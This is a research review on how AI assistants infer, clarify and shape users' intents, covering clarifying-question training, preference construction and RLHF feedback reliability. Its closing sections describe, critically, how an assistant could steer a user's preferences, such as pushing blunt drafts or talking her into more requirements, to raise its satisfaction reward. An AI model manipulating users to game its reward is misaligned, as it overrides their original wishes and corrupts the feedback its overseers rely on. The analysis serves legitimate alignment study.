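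The danger is practical because Shaikh and colleagues have released a simple assistant that passes its predictions to a program that carries them out. They acknowledge that people who often procrastinate may not want help procrastinating. In the earlier study with five people, the assistant handled a similar problem well. It had a record that one participant enjoyed planning trips, so it offered ideas for their honeymoon, although it could have produced a complete travel plan. A forecast that the participant would spend the evening comparing hotels would not have shown that they wanted to do it themselves.

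To score guesses about a person's aim, researchers need a record of the aim as well as the actions. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used data from 90 phone users who wrote a short statement of what they were doing when they switched between apps. A model had to divide a stream of actions into segments, one for each intention, and describe each intention. It also had to predict the next intention from the earlier ones.

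The best model divided the actions by intention perfectly, but this was easier because people wrote their statements when they switched apps, and a change of app is easy to detect. Its descriptions of the intentions had an average similarity of only 0.50 to what users had written, on a scale where identical texts score 1. For predicting the next intention, the best similarity was 0.42. These scores are hard to interpret, since 0.50 doesn't mean that half of the descriptions were right. Still, the results show that a model can find exactly where one intention ends and another begins without being able to describe either well.

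The statements also describe only modest aims. Yan and colleagues' example of an intention is ordering a Starbucks latte without ice through a particular app. The user may want the drink for herself or for a visitor, which could matter a great deal if the café has run out of lattes. Goals form a hierarchy, in which a person reaches for a coffee machine to get coffee and gets coffee to serve some further goal. A model can correctly identify a goal at one level without having any information about the goal above it.

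Even a person's immediate aim can be unclear from the screen. For *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 54 novices using software such as Photoshop and PowerPoint while thinking aloud, the kind of report Ericsson and Simon considered most reliable. Someone who repeatedly presses "undo" may be confused or deliberately refining a design. A confused user might welcome an explanation, but it would only interrupt someone who is refining a design.

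Yang and colleagues used the spoken commentary to label what people were doing, what they wanted and whether they needed help. They then showed eight AI models the screen recordings without sound. Accuracy was only 44.6% for identifying which of nine states the user was in, such as exploring options or feeling frustrated, and 55.0% for predicting what help, if any, the user needed. When the models also received the labels for the user's state and intent, accuracy on help rose by as much as 50.2 percentage points in the weakest model. Some of this gain may be due to how the labels were made. A language model drafted all of them from the same commentary before people checked them, so a label for intent could reveal the answer about help.

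## Clarifying questions when the person has a fixed target

If an assistant can't tell from someone's behaviour what she wants, it can ask her. Reference librarians had long done this when Taylor interviewed some of them, at places such as Bell Labs and the RAND Corporation, about how they find out what a visitor is looking for. His report, *Question-Negotiation and Information-Seeking in Libraries* (1967), which became an influential article the following year, distinguishes four levels of need.

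The *visceral need* may be only a vague dissatisfaction that the person can't put into words. The *conscious need* is a mental description of it, still ambiguous and rambling. The *formalized need* is a clear statement of the question. The *compromised need* is the question the person puts to the library, adapted to what they think the library can supply. For example, the user with the product might feel uneasy about the next board meeting, then realise she doesn't know how her product compares with its rivals. She might turn this into a question about the features that corporate customers care about, but ask the librarian only for last year's market report.

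The librarian works back from the compromised need to the formalized one and, if possible, to the conscious one. One librarian told Taylor about a visitor who wanted information on "contact terminals". The librarian asked whether he meant the spring terminals in plugs and jacks, then soldered ones, and after a few exchanges learned that he meant the wrapped type. Each answer ruled out a possibility. The visitor seems to have known which type he meant from the start, so his intent was underexpressed. Librarians also try to learn why the person is asking, what they already know and what kind of answer they would accept.

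Taylor presents the levels as convenient points along a continuum, and he had no measurements to support them. He also observes that people often change what they would accept as an answer during the search, so a librarian's questions don't always uncover an intent that existed at the start. In the experiments that follow, the researchers fixed the target before anyone asked a question.

### What a question is worth

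The *value of information* is how much the expected outcome improves if the assistant gets an answer before it acts. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question a as follows:

V(a) = E[ max E(U(y) | answer to a) ] − max E(U(y))

U(y) is the value of outcome y to the user, and each "max" picks the outcome with the highest expected value. The first term is the highest expected value once the assistant has heard the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. The second is the highest expected value if the assistant acts without asking.

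Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the user wants an analysis of corporate customers, 0.3 that she wants one of shoppers, and 0.2 that she wants one of public bodies. The right document is worth 1 to her and any other is worth 0. If the assistant starts writing immediately, it should choose corporate customers, which gives an expected value of 0.5.

It could first ask, "Is this about corporate customers?" Half the time she says yes, and the document is certain to be right. If she says no, the probabilities for shoppers and public bodies rise to 0.6 and 0.4, so the assistant writes about shoppers and is right 60% of the time. The expected result is

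0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

and the question is worth 0.3. A complete answer to "Which customers?" would bring the expected result to 1, so that question is worth 0.5. If the user picks her answer at random, the assistant learns nothing and can still expect only 0.5. Occasional mistakes are costly too. If she answers the yes-or-no question wrongly one time in five, the expected result falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and the question loses more than half its value.

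An assistant should ask a clarifying question only if the benefit outweighs the interruption. A question has no benefit if no possible answer would change what the assistant does, as when the user has left the detail open.

The calculation assumes that one of the three intents is already the user's. Like inverse planning, it also needs a list of possible intents, which real requests rarely supply. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to approximate the value of a question, and Pranav M R and colleagues trace these efforts back several decades. In 1999, Eric Horvitz recommended that software ask users about their goals when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Later programs ranked possible questions about posts on a technical forum by how useful the answers were likely to be. In 2023, Li and colleagues had language models question people about their preferences. A 2024 method called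 STaR-GATE trained a model on simulated conversations, keeping those that made a reference answer more probable.

### Recovering hidden details

Pranav M R and colleagues wanted to train an assistant to ask about the most important details a user has left out. To know which details were missing, they removed them themselves, as Peng did in the prompting experiments. They started with long, human-written descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into details and wrote a yes-or-no question for each one, such as "Is the car red?" The researchers then hid between 1 and 15 details, choosing important ones more often, and another model wrote a short, natural request from the rest. They set aside 78 of the resulting 479 requests for the final test.

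The assistant, an open model called Qwen3-8B, received only the request. It could put questions to a simulated user, a language model that had the full description but was under instructions to answer only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote its own description of the picture, and a judge model ran the checks on it. The reward was the share of the hidden details that appeared in this description:

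reward = (1/k) Σ χᵢ

Here k is the number of hidden details, and χᵢ is 1 if the description passes the check for detail i and 0 if it doesn't. If the hidden details are a red car, a cat, a wet road and an evening sky, and the description mentions only the red car and the cat, the reward is 0.5.

In training, the assistant held 32 separate conversations about each request, and the method reinforced the ones that scored above the group's average. This favours asking questions, because a detail the assistant can guess from the request alone will appear in most of the 32 descriptions and give none of them much of an advantage.

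With a patient simulated user and one question per hidden detail, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained one recovered 78.2%. Without questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so training had not made the assistant better at guessing. A second version, trained with simulated users who could lose patience and stop answering, recovered 76.4% with a patient user and 18.2% without questions. Despite this training, it was no better than the first version at dealing with impatient users.

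Part of the improvement came from longer questions. The trained assistants' questions were 22 to 37 words longer on average, and a long question can cover several details at once, so two assistants that ask the same number of questions may not be asking for the same amount of information. In other tests, the assistant decided when to stop. Training raised recovery in those tests by 45 to 58 percentage points, but by only 6 to 17 after the researchers adjusted for the number of questions and the length of the questions, answers and final descriptions. This adjustment is probably too strict, since training was partly meant to teach the assistant to ask more questions and fuller ones.

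The trained assistants also stopped too early when they could choose how many questions to ask, and recovered 7 to 13 points less than when they had to ask one for each hidden detail. An assistant in ordinary use has no such quota, because nobody can tell it how many details a user has left out.

### People with a picture in front of them

The researchers then tried the assistant on 76 people, who completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a photograph and wrote a prompt intended to reproduce it. The assistant asked one question at a time until the participant wanted to stop or had answered 15. It then wrote a final description, which an image generator turned into a picture. Each participant did three rounds with the untrained assistant and three with the trained one, in random order.

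The trained assistant came closer to the target than the untrained one, although participants gave it fewer answers per round (2.81, compared with 4.90). Closeness here is the cosine similarity of embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings of two pictures or texts point in exactly the same direction. With the trained assistant, the final picture's similarity to the photograph was 0.0160 higher than that of a picture generated from the participant's first prompt. With the untrained assistant, it was 0.0085 higher. For the written descriptions, the gains were 0.0350 with the trained assistant and 0.0177 with the untrained one.

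The trained assistant roughly doubled the gains, but they were small, and Pranav M R and colleagues accept that higher scores may not mean more satisfied users. On one of their four measures, the similarity between the text and the photograph, the final description scored lower than the participant's own prompt with both assistants, though the drop was smaller with the trained one.

People gave fewer answers with the trained assistant, but their exchanges were longer, at 267 words per round compared with 195 for the untrained one. Each round still took about a minute and a half less. The researchers suggest that people stop answering once they feel they have conveyed enough. Some may instead have stopped because the long questions tired them.

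Participants could look at the photograph throughout. The target was therefore complete before the first question and stayed the same during the conversation, and participants could answer any question about it at a glance. This makes the experiment a clean test of whether questions help to convey an underexpressed intent, and they do, at least modestly. But it didn't test how well people know what they want, because the target was on the screen. The user who ordered the competitive analysis can't look at the finished document to see how blunt it should be. She has to remember how blunt she wanted it to be, and she may never have decided.

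The participants left out details that they were looking at, so a gap in a request is poor evidence that the person is undecided. Getting an answer to a question doesn't show that the person had decided before being asked, either. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports 332 requests from ten people who were asked what they would change about some ready-made interfaces, but some of these preferences may have formed only in response to the question.

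### Information gain

Another approach rewards a question for how much it reduces uncertainty about the target, which researchers call its *information gain*. This is only a rough guide to the question's value. In the earlier example, "Is this about corporate customers?" provides 1 bit of information and "Is this about shoppers?" provides 0.88 bits, but either one raises the expected result to 0.8.

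Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, apply the idea to AI agents that handle customers' requests for a shop or an airline. A small separate model reads the conversation each time the agent has used a tool, such as a search of past orders, and decides whether to ask the customer something. Its reward is

R = (1/L) [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

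where G is a written statement of the customer's true goal, L is the statement's length in tokens (words or pieces of words), x is the conversation so far, and Q and A are the question and answer. P is the probability that the small model assigns to the statement. If an answer makes a ten-token statement 4.5 times as probable, the reward is ln(4.5)/10, or about 0.15, which is roughly the average that the model had reached after 200 steps of training. It earns nothing for staying silent and loses points for a question that makes the true goal seem less likely.

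Across five agents, the average share of tasks completed rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with them, with only 0.3 extra steps per task. When an untrained model several times as large asked the questions, it asked more of them, and the agents completed 23.0% of tasks, slightly fewer than with no questions. Most of the improvement came from only 50 airline tasks, so its size is uncertain, and the customers were simulated.

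The agents failed mostly for reasons other than unclear intent. Clarifying questions raised one agent's success rate from 15.4% to 17.8%. When Deng and colleagues gave this agent the customer's full intent at the start, it still completed only 18% of the tasks, so the questions had already achieved almost everything that knowing the intent could.

Success rose as Deng and colleagues let the agent ask more questions, then levelled off or fell. An ideal agent's success would never fall, because it could ignore answers that didn't help. Deng and colleagues think long exchanges distract the agent from the task.

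### Preferences that tend to go together

An answer to one question can also help the assistant predict preferences it hasn't asked about. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CAPE, which uses other users' complete profiles to learn which preferences tend to occur together. In the paper's example, two simulated users want to know why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE asks each of them to rate a conversational tone from 1 (strongly avoid) to 5 (strongly prefer). One answers 5, and CAPE next asks about humour. The other answers 1, and CAPE asks about formal definitions, because people who dislike a chatty tone often want them. After five questions, CAPE uses Bayes' rule to predict the whole profile, and a language model writes the reply.

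Bose and colleagues score each method on a scale where 0% is a generic reply and 100% is a reply written with full knowledge of the profile. CAPE averaged 80.8% over four sets of problems. A much larger language model, trained to ask questions by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), averaged 68.5%.

A method that asked no questions and assumed every user had average preferences averaged 75.5%. CAPE scored only about five points higher after asking five questions, and the larger model scored lower than the method that asked nothing. The choice of questions also made little difference, since asking random questions and then using the learned correlations worked almost as well. CAPE's high score mostly reflects what people in general tend to want, and a user with unusual tastes would benefit less.

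The simulated users answered from a fixed profile and chose from ready-made ratings. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real people can be inconsistent or change their minds. They also cite an evaluation in which 29% of language models' attempts to discover a user's preferences led to a reply that fit those preferences worse than a generic one. Simulated users normally answer truthfully, so the models probably asked about the wrong things or misused what they learned.

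### Whether people check less after being asked

Questions can also affect the person who answers them. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Each decision came with three firm requirements. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Every participant received three recommendations in total, one that met all the requirements and two that each broke one of them.

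The faulty recommendations still followed participants' stated preferences. For example, a participant who wanted to install the lock herself might be recommended one that she could install but that would take two weeks to arrive, although the requirements said it had to be in place within one week.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
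| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty recommendations in which the participant named the fault | 38% | 30% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. The differences in the other rows suggest that questions made people more willing to accept both sound and faulty recommendations. People who had answered questions told the two apart about as well as everyone else did. The gap in acceptance between sound and faulty recommendations was 24 points for them and 22 for everyone else.

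Some of the extra acceptance was justified. Recommendations that followed a participant's answers suited her better, and participants who had answered questions asked for fewer changes based on taste. But the questions also seem to have drawn attention away from faults in the parts of the recommendation they covered. Participants left a faulty part unchanged 72% of the time and named the fault 23% of the time if the assistant had asked about that part, compared with 59% and 37% if it hadn't.

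Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People may regard a point as settled once they have discussed it. Or they may read a paragraph less critically because it gives them the option they chose, whereas the system picked an option at random for the part it hadn't asked about. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the participants who answered questions also received recommendations that fitted them better.

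In either case, acceptance becomes a less reliable proxy for intent. Participants who had answered questions rated the assistant higher for understanding their requirements and preferences (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9), even though two of its three recommendations had broken a requirement. A developer who relied on such ratings could overestimate how well an assistant that asks questions has understood its users. People might check more carefully when spending their own money, since participants in the study faced no consequences if the lock arrived late.

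### How often assistants ask

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined records of real conversations with earlier OpenAI models, using a language model to label each turn. The assistants asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, and users did so in 6% of theirs. In 45% of their turns, the assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for. For example, an assistant that isn't sure whether someone wants a story or advice on writing one can supply both without asking, but the user then has to find the part she wanted.

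A rate of 2% isn't necessarily too low. Shaikh and colleagues also analysed conversations in which people played the assistant, and they too clarified in 2% of their turns. But their partners had to correct them or reword a request less often than users of the AI systems did, so the human assistants may have had less need to ask.

A better test is whether assistants ask when they should. Shaikh and colleagues collected requests that were likely to lead to a correction or a further question from the user, such as a piece of code with no instructions. Leading models of the time responded with a suitable question or follow-up in only 2.22% of these cases, but scored 96% on requests that needed no question. The requests were selected with a program that predicts how users will reply, and only cases it had predicted correctly were kept. Because the program is only somewhat better than chance,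 some of the requests may not have needed a question, but this could hardly explain a score as low as 2.22%.

In tests, newer models ask clarifying questions more often. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scored models on whether they ask them when they should. The average was 24.2%, and 12 older models scored below 10%, but the newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%. This behavior can be fragile. An older Claude model also scored 67%, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit.

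*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave agents long office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of 100 sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23. Most first questions came between a quarter and halfway through the work, when an agent may already have acted on a wrong guess. GPT-5.2 tended to ask about specific points, such as whether "Q1" meant the first quarter of the financial or calendar year, while Claude asked broader questions, such as about format.

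*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested models on 575 questions with several possible meanings and 425 with only one, and concludes that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. In *ReqElicitGym* (2026), models interviewed simulated clients about the software they needed. The models mostly explored new topics and seldom asked what the client had meant by something. Those clarifying questions were less likely to uncover a hidden requirement than questions about new topics.

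There is less evidence about assistants in everyday use. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, usage data from the AI company Anthropic indicate that its programming agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. Programmers may be unusual, since they often know what the finished program should do and can describe it.

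An assistant could achieve a high rate by asking all the time, but this would annoy people who have no preference about the details, such as which shop the milk comes from. To judge whether the questions were worth asking, researchers would need to know what each answer changed and whether the change brought the result closer to what the person wanted. In simulations, they can check this against the hidden target, but a log of a real conversation contains only what the person said.

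## When the intent forms during the exchange

The user who ordered the competitive analysis may have no fixed target, unlike the people who described photographs to an assistant. If she picks the blunter of two drafts about her firm's weaknesses, she may be recognising something she was already disposed to want or forming a preference as she reads. Psychologists and economists have argued over these two possibilities for more than fifty years, mostly by studying how people choose between gambles.

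### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- Bet A: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- Bet B: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

On average the bets pay almost the same amount:

A: 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95
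B: 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94

Many people choose A if they can play only one bet, because A almost always pays. But when Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, those who had chosen A often put a higher price on B. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

The two answers can't both come from one ranking. Suppose someone prefers A to B but would sell A for $3.50 and B for $5. She would swap B for A and then sell A, ending up with $3.50 in place of something she had priced at $5. The usual explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so people setting one start from the amount they could win and don't adjust enough for the odds. When they choose between the bets, they give the odds more weight.

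Slovic (1995) concluded in *The Construction of Preference* that people often have no complete ranking of their options and put together an answer from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. If this applies to the user, she might choose the gentler of two drafts but ask for a bluntness of 7 out of 10, and there may be no fact about which answer expresses her intent.

The bets are a favourable case for this view because they are unfamiliar and worth almost the same, so a small bias can change how people rank them. By contrast, people do not need to construct a preference for winning $16 over winning $4.

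### Whether the preference was there already

Some economists suspected that people were answering carelessly. In 1979, Grether and Plott tested this by paying participants according to their decisions, and the reversals persisted. Plott later proposed another explanation in *Rational Individual Behaviour in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He argued that people have stable preferences but need practice to discover them. In his account, people act on impulse in an unfamiliar situation, and their choices come to reflect what they want once they have experience, feedback and something at stake.

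Some later evidence supports him. Cox and Grether (1996) ran repeated auctions for bets, and after five rounds people's bids mostly agreed with their choices. But practice may also shape preferences. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) found that bids in repeated auctions tended to move towards the prices people had seen in earlier rounds. Someone who copies the market price becomes more consistent without learning anything about her own tastes. A user who revises drafts with an assistant is in a similar position, because everything she practises on comes from the assistant.

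Simonson (2008) defends a different kind of stability in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* He accepts that the set of options affects what people choose, as much of his earlier work had shown, but argues that people also have *inherent preferences*. These don't depend on the context and may lie dormant until the person encounters the right object. A customer may choose a "medium" pillow because it seems a safe choice between "soft" and "firm", but the labels don't determine how well she sleeps on it.

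Simonson's argument is convincing for pillows, because a person can feel whether one suits her after a few nights. The user has no such test for her document. She could learn from the board's reaction whether the blunt section worked, but not whether she wanted it. The claim that preferences are inherent is also hard to refute, since anything a person comes to like could count as something she was always going to like. Testing it requires someone to predict her preference before she sees the options.

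### Changing the question

Researchers can deliberately change the preferences that people express. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) shows this for the kind of choices used in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Participants learned a game in which a delivery vehicle loses points for driving and gains them for picking up coins and reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes.

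Routes can sensibly be compared by the points scored so far or by the quality of the driving. Suppose each move loses 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50. The vehicle starts six moves away, so the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. On route A, it drives away from the destination for three moves and picks up a coin, which gives −2 points. On route B, it drives towards the destination for three moves, which gives −3. Someone who counts the points so far therefore prefers A. But A leaves the vehicle nine moves away, so it can finish with at most −2 + 50 − 9 = 39. After B it can still finish with 44, so someone who judges the quality of the driving prefers B.

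Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed three groups of nine people the same pairs of routes and asked each group a different question. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", the question "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards counting points. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, a third wording moved answers significantly towards a standard the researchers were not aiming for.

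Training had a larger effect. Two groups of ten people learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised with feedback and then judged 50 pairs. Both groups moved clearly towards the standard they had learned. When other participants trained in one game and then judged routes in another, only the training in counting points carried over. The researchers suspect that the harder calculation had tired people out.

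The results are weak evidence of how other people would respond, because the groups were very small and the significance tests compared individual judgments, of which each person gave dozens. The experiments also support a weaker claim than Slovic's, because everyone learned the same point values, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people express their preferences without changing the underlying values. Even a user with a settled intent could give different, equally honest answers to "Which draft do you prefer?" and "Which draft shows better judgment?"

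### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much of the feedback used to train language models may not reflect genuine preferences. A person who rates a reply may have a real preference, construct one on the spot, misread the task, or have no view and give a number because the form requires one. Political scientists have known about this last possibility since the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random between surveys.

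The researchers searched existing collections of ratings for people who had rated two very similar items. In one collection, PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was, the scores differed by that much in 240 of 673 pairs (36%). One person gave the same routine exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a request for help with disabling a nuclear reactor's safeguards 100 for harm, and an equivalent request in different words 0.

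Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They attributed 25 to the absence of any preference, 14 to a constructed preference, four to mistakes and one to a genuine but unsettled preference. The classification depends heavily on the content of the exchange. They counted inconsistent ratings of a greeting as an absent preference because a greeting offers little to have a preference about. They counted inconsistent ratings of a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as a constructed preference because a person could reasonably find the answer either balanced or evasive. This reasoning is plausible, but the scores alone could not have separated the two groups.

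Inconsistency also affects what a model would learn from the ratings. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The consistent raters were not necessarily reporting real preferences, because someone who scores everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and that alone could explain why high scores and consistency went together. Still, people were often consistent. For three pairs of requests with the same meaning, 71% of the paired ratings differed by no more than 15 points.

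### A simulated user who does not know yet

DiscoverLLM, by Kim and colleagues, trains an assistant for people who cannot yet say what they want. Each simulated user has one or more trees of requirements. "Includes an animal" might branch into "includes a pet", and this into "includes a cat" and "is set indoors". The user starts with a few general requirements and can discover a specific one only after the more general one above it. If I is the set discovered so far, the requirements the user could discover next are

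R(I) = {v : parent(v) ∈ I and v ∉ I}

A language model built the trees by listing the requirements that an existing story, article or drawing satisfied, making the list more general in stages, and arranging the results by how specific they were. This produced an average of about 27 requirements per work.

The user discovers a requirement when the assistant asks about it directly or produces something that satisfies it. Suggesting a related alternative also helps, by adding 0.25 to a running score. When the score passes a random threshold between 0 and 1, the requirement moves up one stage, from undiscovered to emerging or from emerging to discovered. For example, if the user would like a cat and the assistant suggests a dog, a rabbit and a horse, the score is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.6, the cat becomes an emerging requirement.

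A user who has discovered that they want a cat can ask for one. If that intent is still emerging, they can only hint at it, for example by asking for a smaller and more domestic animal. If it is undiscovered, they can say only that something about the subject feels wrong. Asking "What kind of pet?" before the user has discovered the intent therefore achieves nothing, but asking "Would you like a cat?" or showing them a draft with a cat in it works.

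The assistant's reward for each reply is the number of newly discovered requirements minus a penalty for length:

reward = new discoveries − min(0.001 × max(0, length − 250), 1)

Length is measured in tokens, and the threshold is 250, or 500 in the last kind of training. With the threshold at 250, a 650-token reply that leads to two discoveries earns 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. The penalty never exceeds 1, so an extra discovery always adds at least as much to the reward as shortening the reply.

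Kim and colleagues gave each assistant a discovery score based on the requirements it had uncovered after five turns, leaving out those that every assistant uncovered or that none did. Suppose at least one assistant uncovered each of 18 requirements, and every assistant uncovered the same eight of them. An assistant that uncovered 12 would score (12 − 8)/(18 − 8), or 40%. In creative writing, the best trained version of the model Qwen3-8B scored 45.2. The untrained model scored 39.0 with instructions to help users discover their intent and 35.2 without them. The trained version's final texts also met slightly more of the most specific requirements (33.7 compared with 30.8 on a similar scale). The gains varied, and a Llama model showed none on technical writing.

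Offering options worked better than asking questions partly because Kim and colleagues had designed the simulated users that way. Instructing the Llama model to support discovery lowered its score for drawings from 45.6 to 40.0, because it mostly asked questions that the simulated users were unable to answer. The trained model kept its lead when other language models played the user and when some of the rules changed, but the rule about what users can say stayed the same. Unlike the simulated users, a real person who is asked "What kind of pet?" may realise that she wants a cat.

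### Seventy-five real users

Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned 75 people to write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants. Each person exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant and then rated the interaction from 1 to 10. A rating of 8 or more was given by 84% of people who used the trained assistant, 80% who used the ordinary model and 72% who used the ordinary model instructed to support discovery.

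If the groups were equal in size, these figures correspond to 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the trained assistant beat the ordinary one by one person. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference between any two is more than 20 percentage points in either direction. The results are therefore compatible with a useful improvement, no improvement or a moderate decline. Some participants said the trained assistant had anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming or rather similar.

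Kim and colleagues also used the conversations to check one of the model's assumptions, that people keep the requirements they have discovered. They found a real reversal in only four of the 75 conversations, such as a switch from free verse to rhyme. The researchers checked only the possible reversals that a language model had first flagged, so the count would omit any it missed.

Reversals would probably be rare whether people discover their intent or construct it. Someone with no view about rhyme could see a free-verse draft, like it, and stay with free verse to the end. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that DiscoverLLM's simulation leaves out construction, so neither the higher discovery scores nor the rarity of reversals is evidence about whether people discover or construct their intent.

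### Recognising an option

Software designers have long worked on the gap between what people want and what they manage to ask for. In the 1980s, Donald Norman and colleagues described a *gulf of execution*, between a person's aim and the actions a machine allows, and a *gulf of evaluation*, between what the machine shows and what the person needs to know about the result. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) adds a third gulf, which people face before typing a prompt. They have to picture what a language model could produce, what a good result would look like and which instructions would lead to it. People who can't do this may still recognise a good result when they see one.

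*IntentFlow* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a person's goal, such as writing a cover letter, from more detailed wishes about tone or structure, which may emerge, change or fade during the exchange. The paper's writing tool lists these wishes beside the text, lets the user adjust them and links each one to the passages it affects. Twelve people tried both the tool and an ordinary chat interface. With the tool, they tended to check how a wish had affected the text, revise the wish, and gradually settle on the ones they wanted to keep. They also found it easier to express what they wanted. Such a list shows researchers when each wish appeared, which is often unclear from a chat log, but the person may have had the wish before it was listed.

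*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents stylistic choices as sliders. The program has a language model answer the same prompt 30 times and finds the main dimensions along which the model's internal activity varies between answers. A second model names up to three of these dimensions, such as "formality" or "vividness". Moving a slider changes the first model's internal activity as it writes a new version.

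Sixteen people revised drafts with the sliders and with ordinary prompts. Before seeing the sliders, they wrote down what they intended to change. All 16 later agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for those changes in a prompt. They found the sliders much less demanding than prompts and finished each task in an average of 3.2 minutes with the sliders, compared with 5.7 with prompts. They rated their success about the same with both.

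Some of the comments suggest different kinds of intent. One person wanted a message to have "more seriousness" and recognised "formality" as "what I meant", so this intent was probably underexpressed. Another wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable and was pleased to find a slider called "dissonance", saying "I couldn't think of how to describe it nor did I know to." This person may have already wanted that quality without having a word for it, or may have got the idea from the slider's name.

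Mallavarapu and Gu did not compare their sliders with sliders from another source. People may agree that they wanted almost any sensible adjustment once they have tried it. Participants also gave these ratings after using the sliders, and by then some may have come to want what the sliders did.

### Intents that change without notice

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, September 2026) presents a benchmark that combines unclear requests with changes of mind. Each simulated user starts with a definite intent but makes a request that leaves out or misstates part of it. The user has limited patience, which runs down when the assistant asks a question and faster when it proposes something wrong. At certain points the user may switch to a related intent without saying so. A question can also cause a change. For example, asking about colour may lead the user to reconsider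 it.

In shopping tasks, an assistant that asked no questions succeeded 52.5% of the time, compared with 58.0% for the best assistant that asked questions. The gap was larger in retail customer service, where the rates were 49.9% and 71.6%. On average, no assistant got the simulated shoppers to reveal even half of their hidden requirements. Success also fell when users could change their minds, though it fell less for assistants that asked better questions.

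Zhang and colleagues also analysed 16,596 sessions from a commercial platform for AI agents. Among the sessions on which two judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between the request and the intent. The judges worked from intents that the platform had extracted from its own records, so the figure depends on how good those extractions were. Company policy prevents the researchers from releasing the data.

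The benchmark is more realistic than tests with a single fixed target, but its users are never undecided. When one intent ends, a complete new one immediately replaces it, and the program can always check the assistant's work against the current intent. If the assistant's own question caused the change, serving the new intent still counts as success.

### When the assistant shapes the intent

Suppose the user would at first value a gentle section on her firm's weaknesses at 6 and a blunt one at 4. After an afternoon of well-written blunt drafts, she would value the gentle one at 3 and the blunt one at 9. Training an assistant to maximize her final satisfaction would reward it for spending the afternoon on blunt drafts. Her satisfaction would be genuine, but it would not show that she wanted a blunt section when she typed her request. By her original standards, the assistant would have given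 her a section worth 4 instead of one worth 6.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem formally. It writes the person's reward function as R_θ(s, a), where s is the situation, a is the assistant's action and θ stands for what the person currently values. The assistant's actions can change θ, so the analysis has to specify which θ counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find that each either permits influence the person might not want or makes the assistant too cautious.

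Scoring the assistant by the person's values at each moment, or at the end, can reward it for making her easier to please. Using her original values would hold her to the gentle section even if she had changed her mind for a good reason, such as learning that the board likes plain speaking. A stricter rule allows only actions that both her earlier and later selves would judge better than doing nothing, but there may be very few of these. The choice is harder if her intent was indeterminate, because she may never have had an original 6 and 4 to protect.

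The same problem would arise if someone used DiscoverLLM's reward with real people. Without a tree to check against, a program could count only the requirements a person states, and an assistant could raise the count by talking the person into more of them.

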